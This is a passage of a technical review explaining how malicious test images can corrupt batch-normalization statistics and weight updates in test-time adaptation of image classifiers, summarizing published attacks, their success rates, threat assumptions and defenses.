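# Attacks on test-time adaptation through malicious test data

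## How test-time adaptation lets one user's input affect another's prediction

Test-time adaptation (TTA) methods continue to adjust a trained machine-learning model after deployment, using only the unlabeled inputs it receives. They aim to keep the model accurate when those inputs differ from its training data. When several people share one model, this creates a security problem, because each person's input helps determine the adjusted model, which then classifies everyone's inputs. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia et al., 2023) described the first attack of this kind, in which a few crafted images made a classifier mislabel other people's unaltered images.

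Distribution shift is a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. For example, a camera produces grainy pictures in poor light. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) imitate this grain with Gaussian noise in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. In *SoTTA*, Gong, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained a network on clean photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of object, and tested it on images with the heaviest grade of that noise. It classified 26.0% of them correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. Recomputing one set of the network's internal averages from the noisy images, without changing any weights, raised accuracy to 67.0%. That gain is the reason to use test-time adaptation (TTA), but those averages are also the easiest part for an attacker to exploit.

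### One batch, from arrival to prediction

Large systems usually process inputs in groups because graphics processors handle hundreds or thousands of inputs far more efficiently together than one at a time. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* that services already group inputs from streams that may carry thousands per second. A TTA system adapts to each group it processes, called a test batch. Suppose a test batch contains 200 images, with 190 from ordinary users (benign samples) and 10 from an attacker (malicious samples).

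The images pass through the layers of the source model, meaning the trained model before any adaptation. In many image networks some of these layers perform batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. For each internal feature, the layer computes

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma \hat{x}_i + \beta .$$

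Here $x_i$ is the activation (the internal value) that input $i$ produces, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are a mean and a variance, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ during training.

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch. For deployment, Ioffe and Szegedy replaced them with fixed values estimated from the training data because, they wrote, "we want the output to depend only on the input, deterministically." The simplest TTA method, test-time batch normalization (TeBN), discards these fixed values and recomputes the mean and variance over the current test batch (for images, over every position in every image). Noise pushes activations outside the range that later layers were trained on, and normalizing with the noisy batch's own statistics brings them back.

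In a toy case with four inputs and one feature, the activations are 3, 1, 2 and 2. Their mean is 2 and their variance is 0.5, so the 3 normalizes to about 1.41. If the user who submitted one of the 2s instead sends an input that produces a 10, the mean becomes 4 and the variance 12.5, and the 3 normalizes to about −0.28. Many networks then set negative values to zero, which erases a feature that was strongly present in one user's image because of another user's input. With stored statistics, the 3 would still have normalized to 1.41, whatever the other user sent. A real network repeats this calculation in many layers, each using activations that the previous one has already altered.

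Many systems go further and update weights. TENT, the standard method, comes from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*. It has no true labels to learn from, so it uses the model's own confidence, which it measures by the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

$$H(\hat{y}) = -\sum_c p(\hat{y}_c)\,\log p(\hat{y}_c),$$

where $p(\hat{y}_c)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. A 50/50 split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90/10 split has 0.33. TENT takes one gradient step that lowers the average entropy over the batch, and it moves only $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. The rationale is that confident predictions are more often correct.

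Entropy minimization on a single prediction has a useless solution, which is to put all the probability on the class that is already most likely. Wang and colleagues avoid this by optimizing shared parameters over many predictions jointly. Because this coupling between inputs helps make the method work, an engineer can't simply remove it.

Then the predictions go back to the users. In TENT's default setting they leave before the weight update takes effect, so malicious samples act on their own batch through the statistics and on the next batch through the weights. Some systems update first and predict afterwards, in which case both effects reach the current batch. (Attack papers differ on this point, and it changes what an attack can exploit.)

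Wang and colleagues measured an error rate on the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images of 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with recomputed statistics and 14.3% with TENT, so most of the benefit came from the statistics alone. Adaptation does not always help. When a model trained on simple handwritten digits was tested on photographs of house numbers, TENT raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Nado and colleagues also found mixed results for recomputed statistics on more natural shifts.

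### The methods that attackers target

Seven methods account for most of the experiments on attack and defense.

- TeBN recomputes the normalization statistics on each test batch and leaves the weights alone.
- TENT does the same and also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower the entropy.
- EATA, from Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, skips uncertain and repetitive inputs when it updates, and penalizes changes to important weights.
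- SAR, from Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, skips uncertain inputs and seeks weights at which small changes barely affect the entropy.
- SoTTA, from Gong and colleagues, updates only on a small memory of confident inputs, balanced across predicted classes.
- CoTTA, from Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, learns from a slowly changing copy of itself and randomly restores some weights to their original values.
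- ROID, from Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023), in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, favors confident and varied inputs and keeps averaging its weights with the source model's.

The slowly changing copy in CoTTA is an EMA teacher, a second model whose weights are an exponential moving average of the updated model's weights. Its predictions serve as pseudo-labels, which are a model's own outputs used as if they were true labels. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) presents SAR², a successor to SAR that adds constraints on the model's internal features. These designs mostly address accidental instability, such as a changing environment or a run of unrepresentative inputs, and they may not stop a deliberate attacker.

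### Why predictions stop being independent

A fixed model computes $\hat{y}_i = f(x_i;\theta_0)$, where $\theta_0$ stands for the source weights. Nobody else's input appears in the formula. An adapted model with batch normalization computes

$$\hat{y}_i = f\big(x_i;\ \theta_t,\ \mu(B_t),\ \sigma^2(B_t)\big), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = A(\theta_t, B_t),$$

where $B_t$ is the test batch at step $t$ and $A$ is the adaptation rule (this version predicts before it updates). The prediction for $x_i$ depends on every other member of $B_t$ through the mean and variance. In continual TTA, where each batch's weight changes carry over to the next, $\theta_t$ also depends on all the batches that came before.

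An attack can therefore be within-batch or cumulative. A within-batch attack changes the predictions for samples that share a batch with the malicious ones. The effects of a cumulative attack build up in the model's weights and harm later users, possibly after the attacker has left.

This dependence can lower accuracy even without an attacker. Gong and colleagues shuffled 10,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images together with 10,000 images of random noise and updated a model on the mixture using entropy minimization. The model gradually adapted to the noise, and its accuracy on the real images dropped substantially.

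Methods that adapt to one input at a time and then reset don't let one user's input affect another's prediction. MEMO (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021), for example, makes several altered copies of an image, averages the model's predictions over them, takes one gradient step that lowers the entropy of the average, and classifies the original image. It then resets the model before the next image, so a malicious image can affect only its own prediction. Wu and colleagues exclude such methods from their study for this reason, and add that these methods usually perform worse than batched ones. MEMO also needs extra computation for every input.

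Some changes to test-time adaptation remove only part of the dependence between inputs. TENT has an "episodic" variant that resets the weights after each batch, so earlier batches no longer matter, but inputs within a batch still share normalization statistics. Group normalization and layer normalization compute their statistics from each input separately, but weight updates still carry information from one input to another. Processing inputs one at a time isn't enough either if the weight changes persist. The SAR paper notes that resetting also prevents a system from accumulating what it learned from earlier batches.

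### How this differs from older attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies that same input, for example by adding a faint, computed pattern to a picture. In an attack through test-time adaptation, the attacker doesn't alter the victim's image, so inspecting it for tampering finds nothing.

Training-data poisoning is closer to attacks on TTA. In poisoning, the attacker plants bad examples in the training data before the model is deployed. An attack on TTA requires no access to the training set and no labels, because the attacker submits inputs as any user would. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes attacks on TTA easier to carry out, which seems right as far as access goes. In other respects, the attacker is worse off. A within-batch attack works only if the malicious samples land in the victim's batch. Repeated queries are also less informative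 when the model keeps changing. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) observes that standard query attacks probe a static model many times to estimate how it responds, whereas an adapting model changes with each probe.

### What varies from one attack to another

Published success rates mean little without the conditions behind them, and the conditions differ a great deal.

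Attacks differ in their goals. A targeted attack tries to force a chosen input to a chosen label, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed. An indiscriminate attack tries to raise the benign error rate, the share of benign samples that the adapted model misclassifies. Su and colleagues also call this second quantity "attack success rate", so comparing reported success rates requires care. Other attacks have stealthier goals. Wu and colleagues include one that targets a single input while preserving accuracy on the others, and *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) targets only inputs that carry a particular visual mark.

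Knowledge of the weights matters at least as much. A white-box attacker knows the current weights, including every update so far. A grey-box attacker knows only the source model, which is plausible if the operator started from a public download. A black-box attacker sees only the predictions. An attacker without the current weights can craft inputs on a surrogate model, a local copy or imitation of the deployed model, and hope that they also work on the deployed model. Su and colleagues start from the source model and keep training their surrogate to match the deployed model's predictions on the attacker's queries.

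Studies also differ in how much of other users' data they assume the attacker can see. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues give the attacker read access to the benign samples in the batch, as a malicious insider might have, though they also test an attacker without it. *MedBN* (2024), which proposes a defense, mainly considers a stronger attacker who knows the model, the adaptation method, the defense, the whole batch and its true labels. With the labels, the attacker can calculate directly how wrong each benign prediction has become. Su and colleagues assume the attacker cannot see other users' inputs, because cloud services normally prevent it. Researchers disagree about how much the stronger assumptions inflate the apparent risk.

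The share of the batch under the attacker's control also varies. Wu and colleagues tried between 1 and 128 malicious samples in a batch of 200, or 0.5% to 64%. An attacker who supplies most of the batch needs little sophistication. Su and colleagues count every query towards the attacker's budget, including harmless ones, and do not let the attacker inject all the malicious data before adaptation begins.

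Finally, an attack may limit how much it changes each pixel. With no limit, a malicious image can look like static, and an operator who checks inputs might notice it. The usual limit caps the change to each color value. A limit of 8/255 means that no value may move by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which is almost imperceptible. Wu and colleagues set no limit in their main tests and 8/255 in some others, while Nguyen and Nguyen allow 16/255. Wu and colleagues also disguise malicious images with computer-generated snow or fog, so that they blend into a batch of bad-weather pictures.

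### The benchmarks

Nearly all the evidence comes from three sets of artificially corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption, such as pixelation, to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Each type imitates something that happens to real pictures. For example, motion blur imitates the effect of a camera moving quickly, and impulse noise imitates bit errors. Each type has five levels of severity, with 5 the worst, which gives 75 combinations. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C were made in the same way from two collections of small images.

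| Benchmark | Classes | Test images per corruption type and severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 100 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | 50,000 |

Corruption severity is easy to overlook when comparing papers, but a model may err on a tenth of its inputs at one level and half at another, even before an attack. Wu and colleagues ran their attacks at level 3, Gong and colleagues used level 5, and Nguyen and Nguyen covered all five levels on the CIFAR sets but only level 3 on ImageNet-C.

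### Does anyone run a system like this?

The attack papers assume a service that pools inputs from different users, adapts to them together and returns the predictions. One web search found no deployed service that does this. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because Nado and colleagues describe recomputing the batch statistics as a one-line code change, which a company could make without telling anyone. The search did not cover reports of real attacks, so it does not show whether any have occurred. Nguyen and Nguyen say they targeted no deployed systems.

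The closest example to a deployment that the search found is *Unsupervised Test-Time Adaptation of Deep Neural Networks at the Edge*, a case study by Bhardwaj, Diffenderfer and colleagues. It measured the resources adaptation uses on an Nvidia Jetson Xavier NX, a small computer for robots and other autonomous machines. Such a device adapts to its own inputs and has no pool of users to attack. Someone could still place objects in front of its camera, but that is a different threat and takes more work than uploading images to a shared service.

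Operators might also avoid test-time adaptation because it can be unreliable. In 2023, the SAR paper called unstable updating "often a key obstacle" to real-world use. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) proposed monitoring to detect when a model performs so badly despite adaptation that its operators should take it offline and retrain it.

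## Attacks through shared batch statistics

Suppose nine benign samples produce the activations 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2 in one channel of a network. (A channel holds the values for a single feature, such as edges at a certain angle.) Their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is 0.82, so batch normalization turns a 2 into (2 − 1)/0.82 = 1.22. If an attacker adds a tenth sample with an activation of 11, the mean rises to 2, the standard deviation rises to 3.10, and the same benign 2 becomes 0.

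| Benign activation | Normalized without the malicious sample | Normalized with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1.22 | −0.65 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.32 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0 |

The malicious sample raises the mean, which the layer subtracts from every benign value. It also widens the spread, which brings the benign values closer together after normalization. The gap between a benign 2 and a benign 0 shrinks from 2.45 to 0.65. If the network then sets negative values to zero, all nine benign samples come out as 0, and later layers can't use this channel to tell them apart.

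A larger activation than 11 wouldn't achieve much more. *MedBN* contains a proof that one malicious sample can move the mean as far as the attacker likes, but the standard deviation grows along with it. If a share $p$ of the batch has the same enormous activation, every benign value in the channel normalizes to roughly

$$-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}},$$

which is −0.33 when one sample in ten is malicious and −0.23 when one in twenty is. So extreme values can flatten a channel, but to push a particular image into a particular class the attacker has to raise some channels and lower others by the right amounts. The attacker can't set activations directly either. Each pixel of a malicious image affects many channels in many layers at once, so finding useful pixel values takes an optimization.

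For a single layer, Wu and colleagues work out how a malicious activation $x_i$ affects the output for a target image. With $w$ as the weight on the channel and $n$ as the number of samples in the batch, the result is

$$\frac{\partial f(x_{\text{tgt}})}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{w}{n\sigma}\left(1 + z_{\text{tgt}}\,z_i\right),$$

where $z_{\text{tgt}}$ and $z_i$ are the normalized activations of the target and the malicious sample. (The last line of their printed derivation has a minus sign where this plus belongs.) The 1 comes from the change in the mean, and the product comes from the change in the standard deviation. If $w$ is positive, raising the malicious activation lowers the target's output, unless the two activations lie so far apart on opposite sides of the mean that the product drops below −1. The factor $1/n$ means that each malicious sample counts for less in a bigger batch.

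In a deep network, these shifts accumulate from one normalization layer to the next. Wu and colleagues compared the statistics of all 53 batch normalization layers in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with and without an attack. The statistics barely differed in most layers but diverged sharply in the last few. *MedBN* reports a similar pattern in the features of individual images. In the early layers, the features of malicious images lie among those of benign images, because the images differ only by faint noise, but in deeper layers they drift away. A filter applied only to the images or the early layers could therefore miss the attack.

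### The Distribution Invading Attack

Wu and colleagues named their method the Distribution Invading Attack. It has to solve one optimization inside another, because the system adapts to whatever the attacker submits:

$$\min_{X_{\text{mal}}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(\cdot\,;\theta^*(B))\big), \qquad B = X_{\text{mal}} \cup X_{\text{ben}},$$

$$\theta^*(B) = \theta_A^* \cup \{\mu(B),\sigma^2(B)\} \cup \theta_F, \qquad \theta_A^* = \arg\min_{\theta_A}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{TTA}}(B).$$

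Here $X_{\text{mal}}$ and $X_{\text{ben}}$ are the malicious and benign samples in the batch $B$. The adapted model $\theta^*$ consists of the weights $\theta_A$ that the TTA method updates, the batch statistics, and the remaining weights $\theta_F$, which stay fixed. The system adapts to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TTA}}$ (for TENT, the average entropy of the predictions). The attacker searches for images that reduce the attacker's own loss $\mathcal{L}$ after the system has adapted to them. In the experiments, the system updates its weights before it classifies the batch.

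The attacker chooses $\mathcal{L}$ to suit one of three objectives. All three use cross-entropy (CE), which is small when the model gives a high probability to a specified label.

| Objective | Loss that the attacker minimizes | True labels needed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted | $\mathrm{CE}(f(x_{\text{tgt}};\theta^*),\ y')$ | No |
| Indiscriminate | $-\mathrm{CE}(f(X_{\text{ben}};\theta^*),\ y_{\text{ben}})$ | Yes, for every benign sample |
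| Stealthy targeted | $\mathrm{CE}(f(x_{\text{tgt}};\theta^*),\ y') + \omega\,\mathrm{CE}(f(X_{\text{rest}};\theta^*),\ y_{\text{rest}})$ | Yes, for every benign sample except the target |

In the targeted version, $y'$ is the wrong label the attacker wants the image $x_{\text{tgt}}$ to receive. The stealthy version adds a term that keeps the other benign images, $X_{\text{rest}}$, correctly classified. A larger $\omega$ protects them better and leaves the attacker less freedom.

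The attacker finds the images using projected gradient descent, a standard technique that makes many small changes and corrects any that break a limit.

1. Add the current perturbation $\delta$ to the malicious images and combine them with the benign ones.
2. Run the batch through a copy of the model, computing the mean and variance at every batch normalization layer.
3. Optionally, simulate the weight update that the TTA method would make.
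4. Compute the loss, and from it the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each malicious pixel.
5. Update the perturbation with $\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L})\big)$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the change and $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings any pixel that has left the permitted range back to its edge.

Wu and colleagues run 500 rounds with $\alpha$ = 1/255, enough to change a pixel from black to white. If the attacker skips step 3, the malicious pixels can influence the target's prediction only through the batch statistics used to normalize the target.

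Wu and colleagues skip step 3 in most experiments. Most TTA methods make only one small weight update per batch, so treating the weights as unchanged is a reasonable approximation. This shortcut makes the attack about ten times faster and has little effect on its success rate. With 10 malicious samples on ImageNet-C, the shortcut succeeded against TENT in 98.7% of trials and the full version in 98.4%. The attacker also doesn't need to know which TTA method the operator uses, as long as that method recomputes batch statistics.

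The approximation gets worse as the updates get bigger. With 5 malicious samples on ImageNet-C, raising TENT's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.005 lowered the success rate of the attack that uses this approximation from 75.7% to 52.0%. Taking five update steps per batch instead of one lowered it to 58.1%. But with 20 malicious samples, the success rate stayed above 98% for every method tested under either change. The higher learning rate also reduced accuracy on benign images by about 4 points, so it makes a poor defense.

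### How often the attack succeeds

The main experiments use batches of 200 images at corruption severity 3. Each batch is one trial, with a randomly chosen target image and a randomly chosen wrong label. There are 750 trials on each CIFAR benchmark and 375 on ImageNet-C, and the malicious images have no pixel limit. The source models are ResNet-26 for CIFAR and ResNet-50 for ImageNet-C. (The number in such names counts layers.)

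Besides TeBN and TENT, Wu and colleagues attacked four methods that train on pseudo-labels. Hard PL takes the most likely class as the label, and Soft PL takes the full set of predicted probabilities. Robust PL uses a loss that tolerates wrong labels better, and Conjugate PL derives its pseudo-labels from the loss used to train the source model.

| Benchmark | Malicious samples out of 200 | ASR against TeBN | Lowest ASR among the other five methods |
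| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 | 55.5% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 | 46.8% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 | 93.7% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 100% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8% | 57.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 100% | 100% |

Attack success depends more on the benchmark than on the adaptation method. Ten malicious samples succeed at least 92.8% of the time against every method on ImageNet-C, but only 23 to 26% of the time on CIFAR-10-C. Few of the CIFAR-10-C successes are due to chance, since TeBN misclassifies only 10.7% of unattacked images there, and each error could fall on any of nine wrong labels. To succeed almost every time, an attacker needs about 64 malicious samples (32% of the batch) on CIFAR-10-C, about 32 on CIFAR-100-C, and about 16 on ImageNet-C.

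This gap has several possible reasons, which the experiments don't separate. ImageNet-C images measure 224 pixels on a side instead of 32, so each one gives the attacker 49 times as many values to adjust. ResNet-50 also has nearly twice as many batch normalization layers as ResNet-26. And the model is much less accurate on ImageNet-C before any attack, so more of its predictions are probably close to changing.

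That last explanation fits two other results. Attacks succeed more often on more severely corrupted images, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the model's lower confidence on those images. Success rates also vary by type of corruption. With 5 malicious samples on ImageNet-C, the attack on TeBN succeeded in every trial on images with defocus blur and in 48% of trials on images with altered brightness, the corruption that models classify most accurately. Test-time adaptation is most useful on badly corrupted images, so the people who benefit most from it may also be the easiest to attack.

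TeBN is the most vulnerable method in the table, which makes sense because the shortcut targets only the statistics. Weight updates introduce a small mismatch between the attacker's copy and the deployed model, but they offer little protection. A method that selects which samples to learn from can even do worse than TENT. On CIFAR-10-C, 20 malicious samples succeeded 53.1% of the time against ETA, a version of EATA without the penalty on weight changes, compared with 45.7% against TENT. On ImageNet-C, 5 samples succeeded less often against ETA (41.3%) than against TENT (75.7%).

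Small batches don't reliably lower the attack's success rate either. Wu and colleagues kept the malicious share at 10% and varied the batch size from 10 to 200, so the smallest batches held one malicious image. Success against TeBN stayed between 55 and 61% on CIFAR-10-C and at essentially 100% on ImageNet-C, but on CIFAR-100-C it dropped from 93.7% to 75.3% at the smallest size. In general, the attacker's share of the batch matters much more than the number of malicious images, as the formula for extreme activations suggests. Smaller batches do make it harder for the attacker to get an image into the same batch as the victim's.

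#### Damage to everyone in the batch

The relevant baseline for the indiscriminate objective is a system that doesn't adapt. Without adaptation, ResNet-50 misclassifies 60.2% of the ImageNet-C images. TeBN lowers this error rate to 47.8%, and the attack raises it again.

| Malicious samples out of 200 | TeBN's benign error rate on ImageNet-C |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 47.8% |
| 5 | 57.4% |
| 10 | 67.2% |
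| 20 | 79.0% |

Five malicious samples remove most of the gain from adaptation, and ten make the model perform worse than it would have without it. The effect is weaker on the smaller benchmarks. With 40 malicious samples, TeBN's error rate rose from 10.7% to 28.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 34.5% to 58.4% on CIFAR-100-C.

An operator who tracks overall accuracy might notice damage on this scale, and a plain targeted attack with 40 samples can also cause wrong predictions on other images. The stealthy objective reduces that side effect. On CIFAR-10-C, setting $\omega$ to 0.1 cut the accuracy loss on other images to about 2 points. The attack's success rate fell by around 10 points and stayed above 75%, although it fell further on Wide ResNet-28, another image classifier, than on the other networks.

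#### An independent repetition

*MedBN* repeated the attack while testing its own defense. The conditions were harder for the classifier, with a TeBN error rate of 66.6% on ImageNet-C before any attack. The targeted attack succeeded against TeBN in 97.8% of trials with 20 malicious samples on ImageNet-C, and in 83.9% with 40 on CIFAR-10-C. These rates are only slightly below the original ones. On ImageNet-C, the attack also succeeded often against TENT (91.5%) and ETA (94.5%), but less often against SAR (64.5%). Its success rate was only 15.3% against SoTTA, which keeps a running average of the statistics instead of relying on one batch.

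The same group also attacked semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image. They gave a model trained on street photographs computer-generated street scenes in batches of three, with one malicious image in each batch. The attacker could force a chosen pixel in a benign image to a chosen label 69.2% of the time. An indiscriminate version of the attack lowered the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 25.4% to 17.1%. The attack therefore also works on pixel labels, though these results aren't comparable with the ones for classification because the attacker controls a third of the batch.

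### Making the malicious images look ordinary

Because an operator might reject images that look like static, Wu and colleagues tested two kinds of camouflage on ImageNet-C.

One constraint is the usual limit on how much the attacker can change each pixel, which helps hide the changes. At a limit of 8/255, the targeted attack needs 32 malicious samples to reach a success rate close to 100%. That is about twice as many as without a limit, so the constraint is not much of an obstacle. With only 5 malicious samples, the attacker needs a limit of 32/255 to match the unlimited attack.

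The other kind of camouflage imitates bad weather. For snow, the attacker scatters many small flakes at random positions over a clean photograph, then optimizes their brightness and direction using the same loss as before. For fog, the attacker optimizes the inputs to an algorithm that draws random cloud-like textures. With 20 malicious samples in batches of snowy or foggy pictures, the snow attack succeeded 60 to 68% of the time, depending on the adaptation method, and the fog attack 72 to 84% of the time. When the attacker can alter images without limit, the same number of samples achieves 100% success. Each weather result is based on about 25 batches, so a four-point gap between two methods is a difference of one batch.

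### Which models are vulnerable

Wu and colleagues at first guessed that networks with more batch normalization layers would be easier to attack, since each layer gives the attacker another chance to interfere. The results on CIFAR-10-C fit this guess with 40 malicious samples but not with 10.

| Network | Batch normalization layers | ASR, 10 malicious samples | ASR, 40 malicious samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
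| VGG-19 | 16 | 41.7% | 79.1% |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 25 | 16.3% | 93.7% |
| ResNet-26 | 28 | 25.9% | 92.8% |

The rates are for TeBN. VGG-19, which has the fewest layers, is the easiest target for a weak attacker and the hardest for a strong one. Wu and colleagues then narrowed their claim about layer count to cases with enough malicious data. Even the narrower claim is weakly supported, because the three networks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of layer count.

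Training the source model on heavily altered images, a common way to make it more robust, helps a little. Two such schemes, AugMix and DeepAugment, were tested with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. With 5 malicious samples, AugMix lowered the attack's success rate against TeBN from 80.8% to 72.5%, and DeepAugment lowered it to 67.2%. With 20 malicious samples, neither scheme made a difference.

A network without batch normalization has no shared statistics to corrupt. If the attacker also ignores the weight update when computing the gradient, the malicious pixels cannot affect anyone else's prediction and the gradient is zero, so the attacker cannot skip step 3 of the algorithm. Wu and colleagues used a much cruder attack on such a network, which had group normalization instead. They targeted test-time training, which gives the model a second task, predicting how an image has been rotated, and keeps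 training on that task during deployment. The attacker submitted upside-down images to disrupt the rotation task and so spoil the weight updates.

On CIFAR-10-C, the benign error rate rose from 14.5% to 18.8% with 10 upside-down images in a batch of 200, and to 25.4% with 40. The latter rate is close to the 28.0% that the optimized attack caused against TeBN with the same number of samples, although the models differ. The weight updates alone were enough for the upside-down images to work as an attack, and the attacker didn't need any optimization.

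### What the attacker needs to know

The main experiments assume that the attacker knows the model's current weights and can see the whole test batch. TeBN never changes the model's weights, so an attacker can learn them from the source model, which may be public. Wu and colleagues, for example, took their ImageNet models from a public collection. TENT and the pseudo-label methods update their weights with every batch. Su and colleagues, who tested attacks under stricter rules, point out that these updates happen on the provider's servers, where an outsider can't normally see them.

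Su and colleagues also argue that results from an attack on one batch's statistics overstate the danger to adaptation itself, since the attack may leave the weight updates largely unharmed. That is a fair point about later batches, but users whose images are in the attacked batch can still receive wrong labels.

The true labels are a less plausible requirement. A malicious insider might be able to read other users' images, but an operator who had the labels for those images wouldn't need a classifier. The indiscriminate attack needs these labels to reach its high error rates, and the stealthy attack needs them to keep its side effects low, though later attacks do without them. The plain targeted attack doesn't need the labels, so its success rates are stronger evidence.

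Wu and colleagues conceded in a preprint that seeing the batch might be difficult in practice. In the published version, they tested an attacker who can't see the other benign images. This attacker takes random images from the training set, adds noise like that on the target, and uses them as stand-ins. The attacker draws new stand-ins in each round so that the malicious images don't depend on a particular set.

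They also tested an attacker who doesn't know which batch the target will land in. This attacker spreads copies of one malicious image throughout the input stream, so that each batch contains the desired number on average.

| Attacker's knowledge | TeBN, 5 samples | TENT, 5 samples | TeBN, 10 samples | TENT, 10 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sees the whole batch | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
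| Uses stand-in images | 64% | 52% | 100% | 92% |
| Uses stand-in images and doesn't know the batch | 60% | 44% | 100% | 92% |

With 5 malicious samples, the attack is much less effective if the attacker can't see the batch. With 10 the difference is small, and with 20 every version of the attack reached 100% success against all six methods. An attacker who uses stand-ins for the real batch can also prepare the malicious images in advance, whereas one who uses the real batch has to finish 500 rounds of optimization before the system processes that batch.

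The results cover only ImageNet-C with Gaussian noise, again in about 25 batches per setting. The same test on CIFAR-10-C, where the attack was already much weaker, would be useful. The attacker still needs a copy of the target image, because the loss depends on the model's prediction for it, and now also needs suitable training images. Training images are easy to get for a model trained on a public dataset such as ImageNet, but the attacker may not be able to get the target image without knowing in advance what the victim will submit.

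An attacker who doesn't know the batch also needs many more malicious images, which the success rates don't reflect. The attacker must supply 5% of all traffic, or roughly 250 identical copies across the 5,000 images in this experiment, compared with 10 malicious images when the batch is known. A simple check for duplicates would probably catch the copies.

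## Attacks that do not need the true labels

The Distribution Invading Attack can raise the error rate across a whole batch only if the attacker has the true label of every benign image in it. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025) object in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* that nobody attacking a deployed system would have those labels. Even a malicious insider would see only the model's predictions.

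An attacker could instead treat the model's predictions as pseudo-labels and push the model away from them. Rifat and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images in each batch of 200. The attack raised TeBN's benign error rate from 20.0% to only 21.0% with pseudo-labels, compared with 34.1% with true labels.

They blame errors in the pseudo-labels, since models make more mistakes on corrupted images. The error rates don't fit this explanation well. TeBN misclassifies 20% of the images in CIFAR-10-C, so if the pseudo-labels come from its predictions, 80% of them are correct, yet the attack lost over 90% of its effect. It also lost over 90% on CIFAR-100-C, where TeBN misclassifies 51%. On ImageNet-C, where TeBN misclassifies 44%, the attack kept about a third of its effect.

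How the attacker uses the pseudo-labels may matter more. If the attacker recomputes them in every round of the optimization, an image that flips to a wrong class gets that class as its new label, and the attack then pushes the image away from that class, perhaps back to the correct one. Fixing the labels at the start would avoid this. Rifat and colleagues take the labels from the "current model's" predictions but don't specify which version they used, so the failure may partly result from their implementation.

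### Neural collapse and the three losses

Their own method, the Feature Collapse Attack, needs no labels because it measures damage inside the network. A classifier's last layer computes class scores from a list of numbers called the image's features. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes what happens to these features when training continues after the network classifies all its training images correctly. The features of each class bunch more and more tightly around their average, the class mean. The class means end up equally far from the overall average, and the network in effect assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean. This pattern is called neural collapse.

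If a deployed model behaves this way, an attacker can judge how secure a prediction is without knowing whether it is correct. Features that leave their cluster are likely to end up closer to another class.

The pattern holds much less well for test images, especially corrupted ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that features often collapse on training images but not on test images. On ImageNet-C, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, found that the features of misclassified images drift towards the wrong class, and drift further as noise or snow gets heavier. They also point out that nobody can compute true class means from unlabeled images. Rifat and colleagues instead estimate them by averaging the features of images that the model assigns to the same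 class.

The attack has three losses, each a sum over the benign images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ncc}} = \sum_i d(h_i, c_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{col}} = \sum_i d(h_i, g), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sc}} = \sum_i d(h_i, h_i').$$

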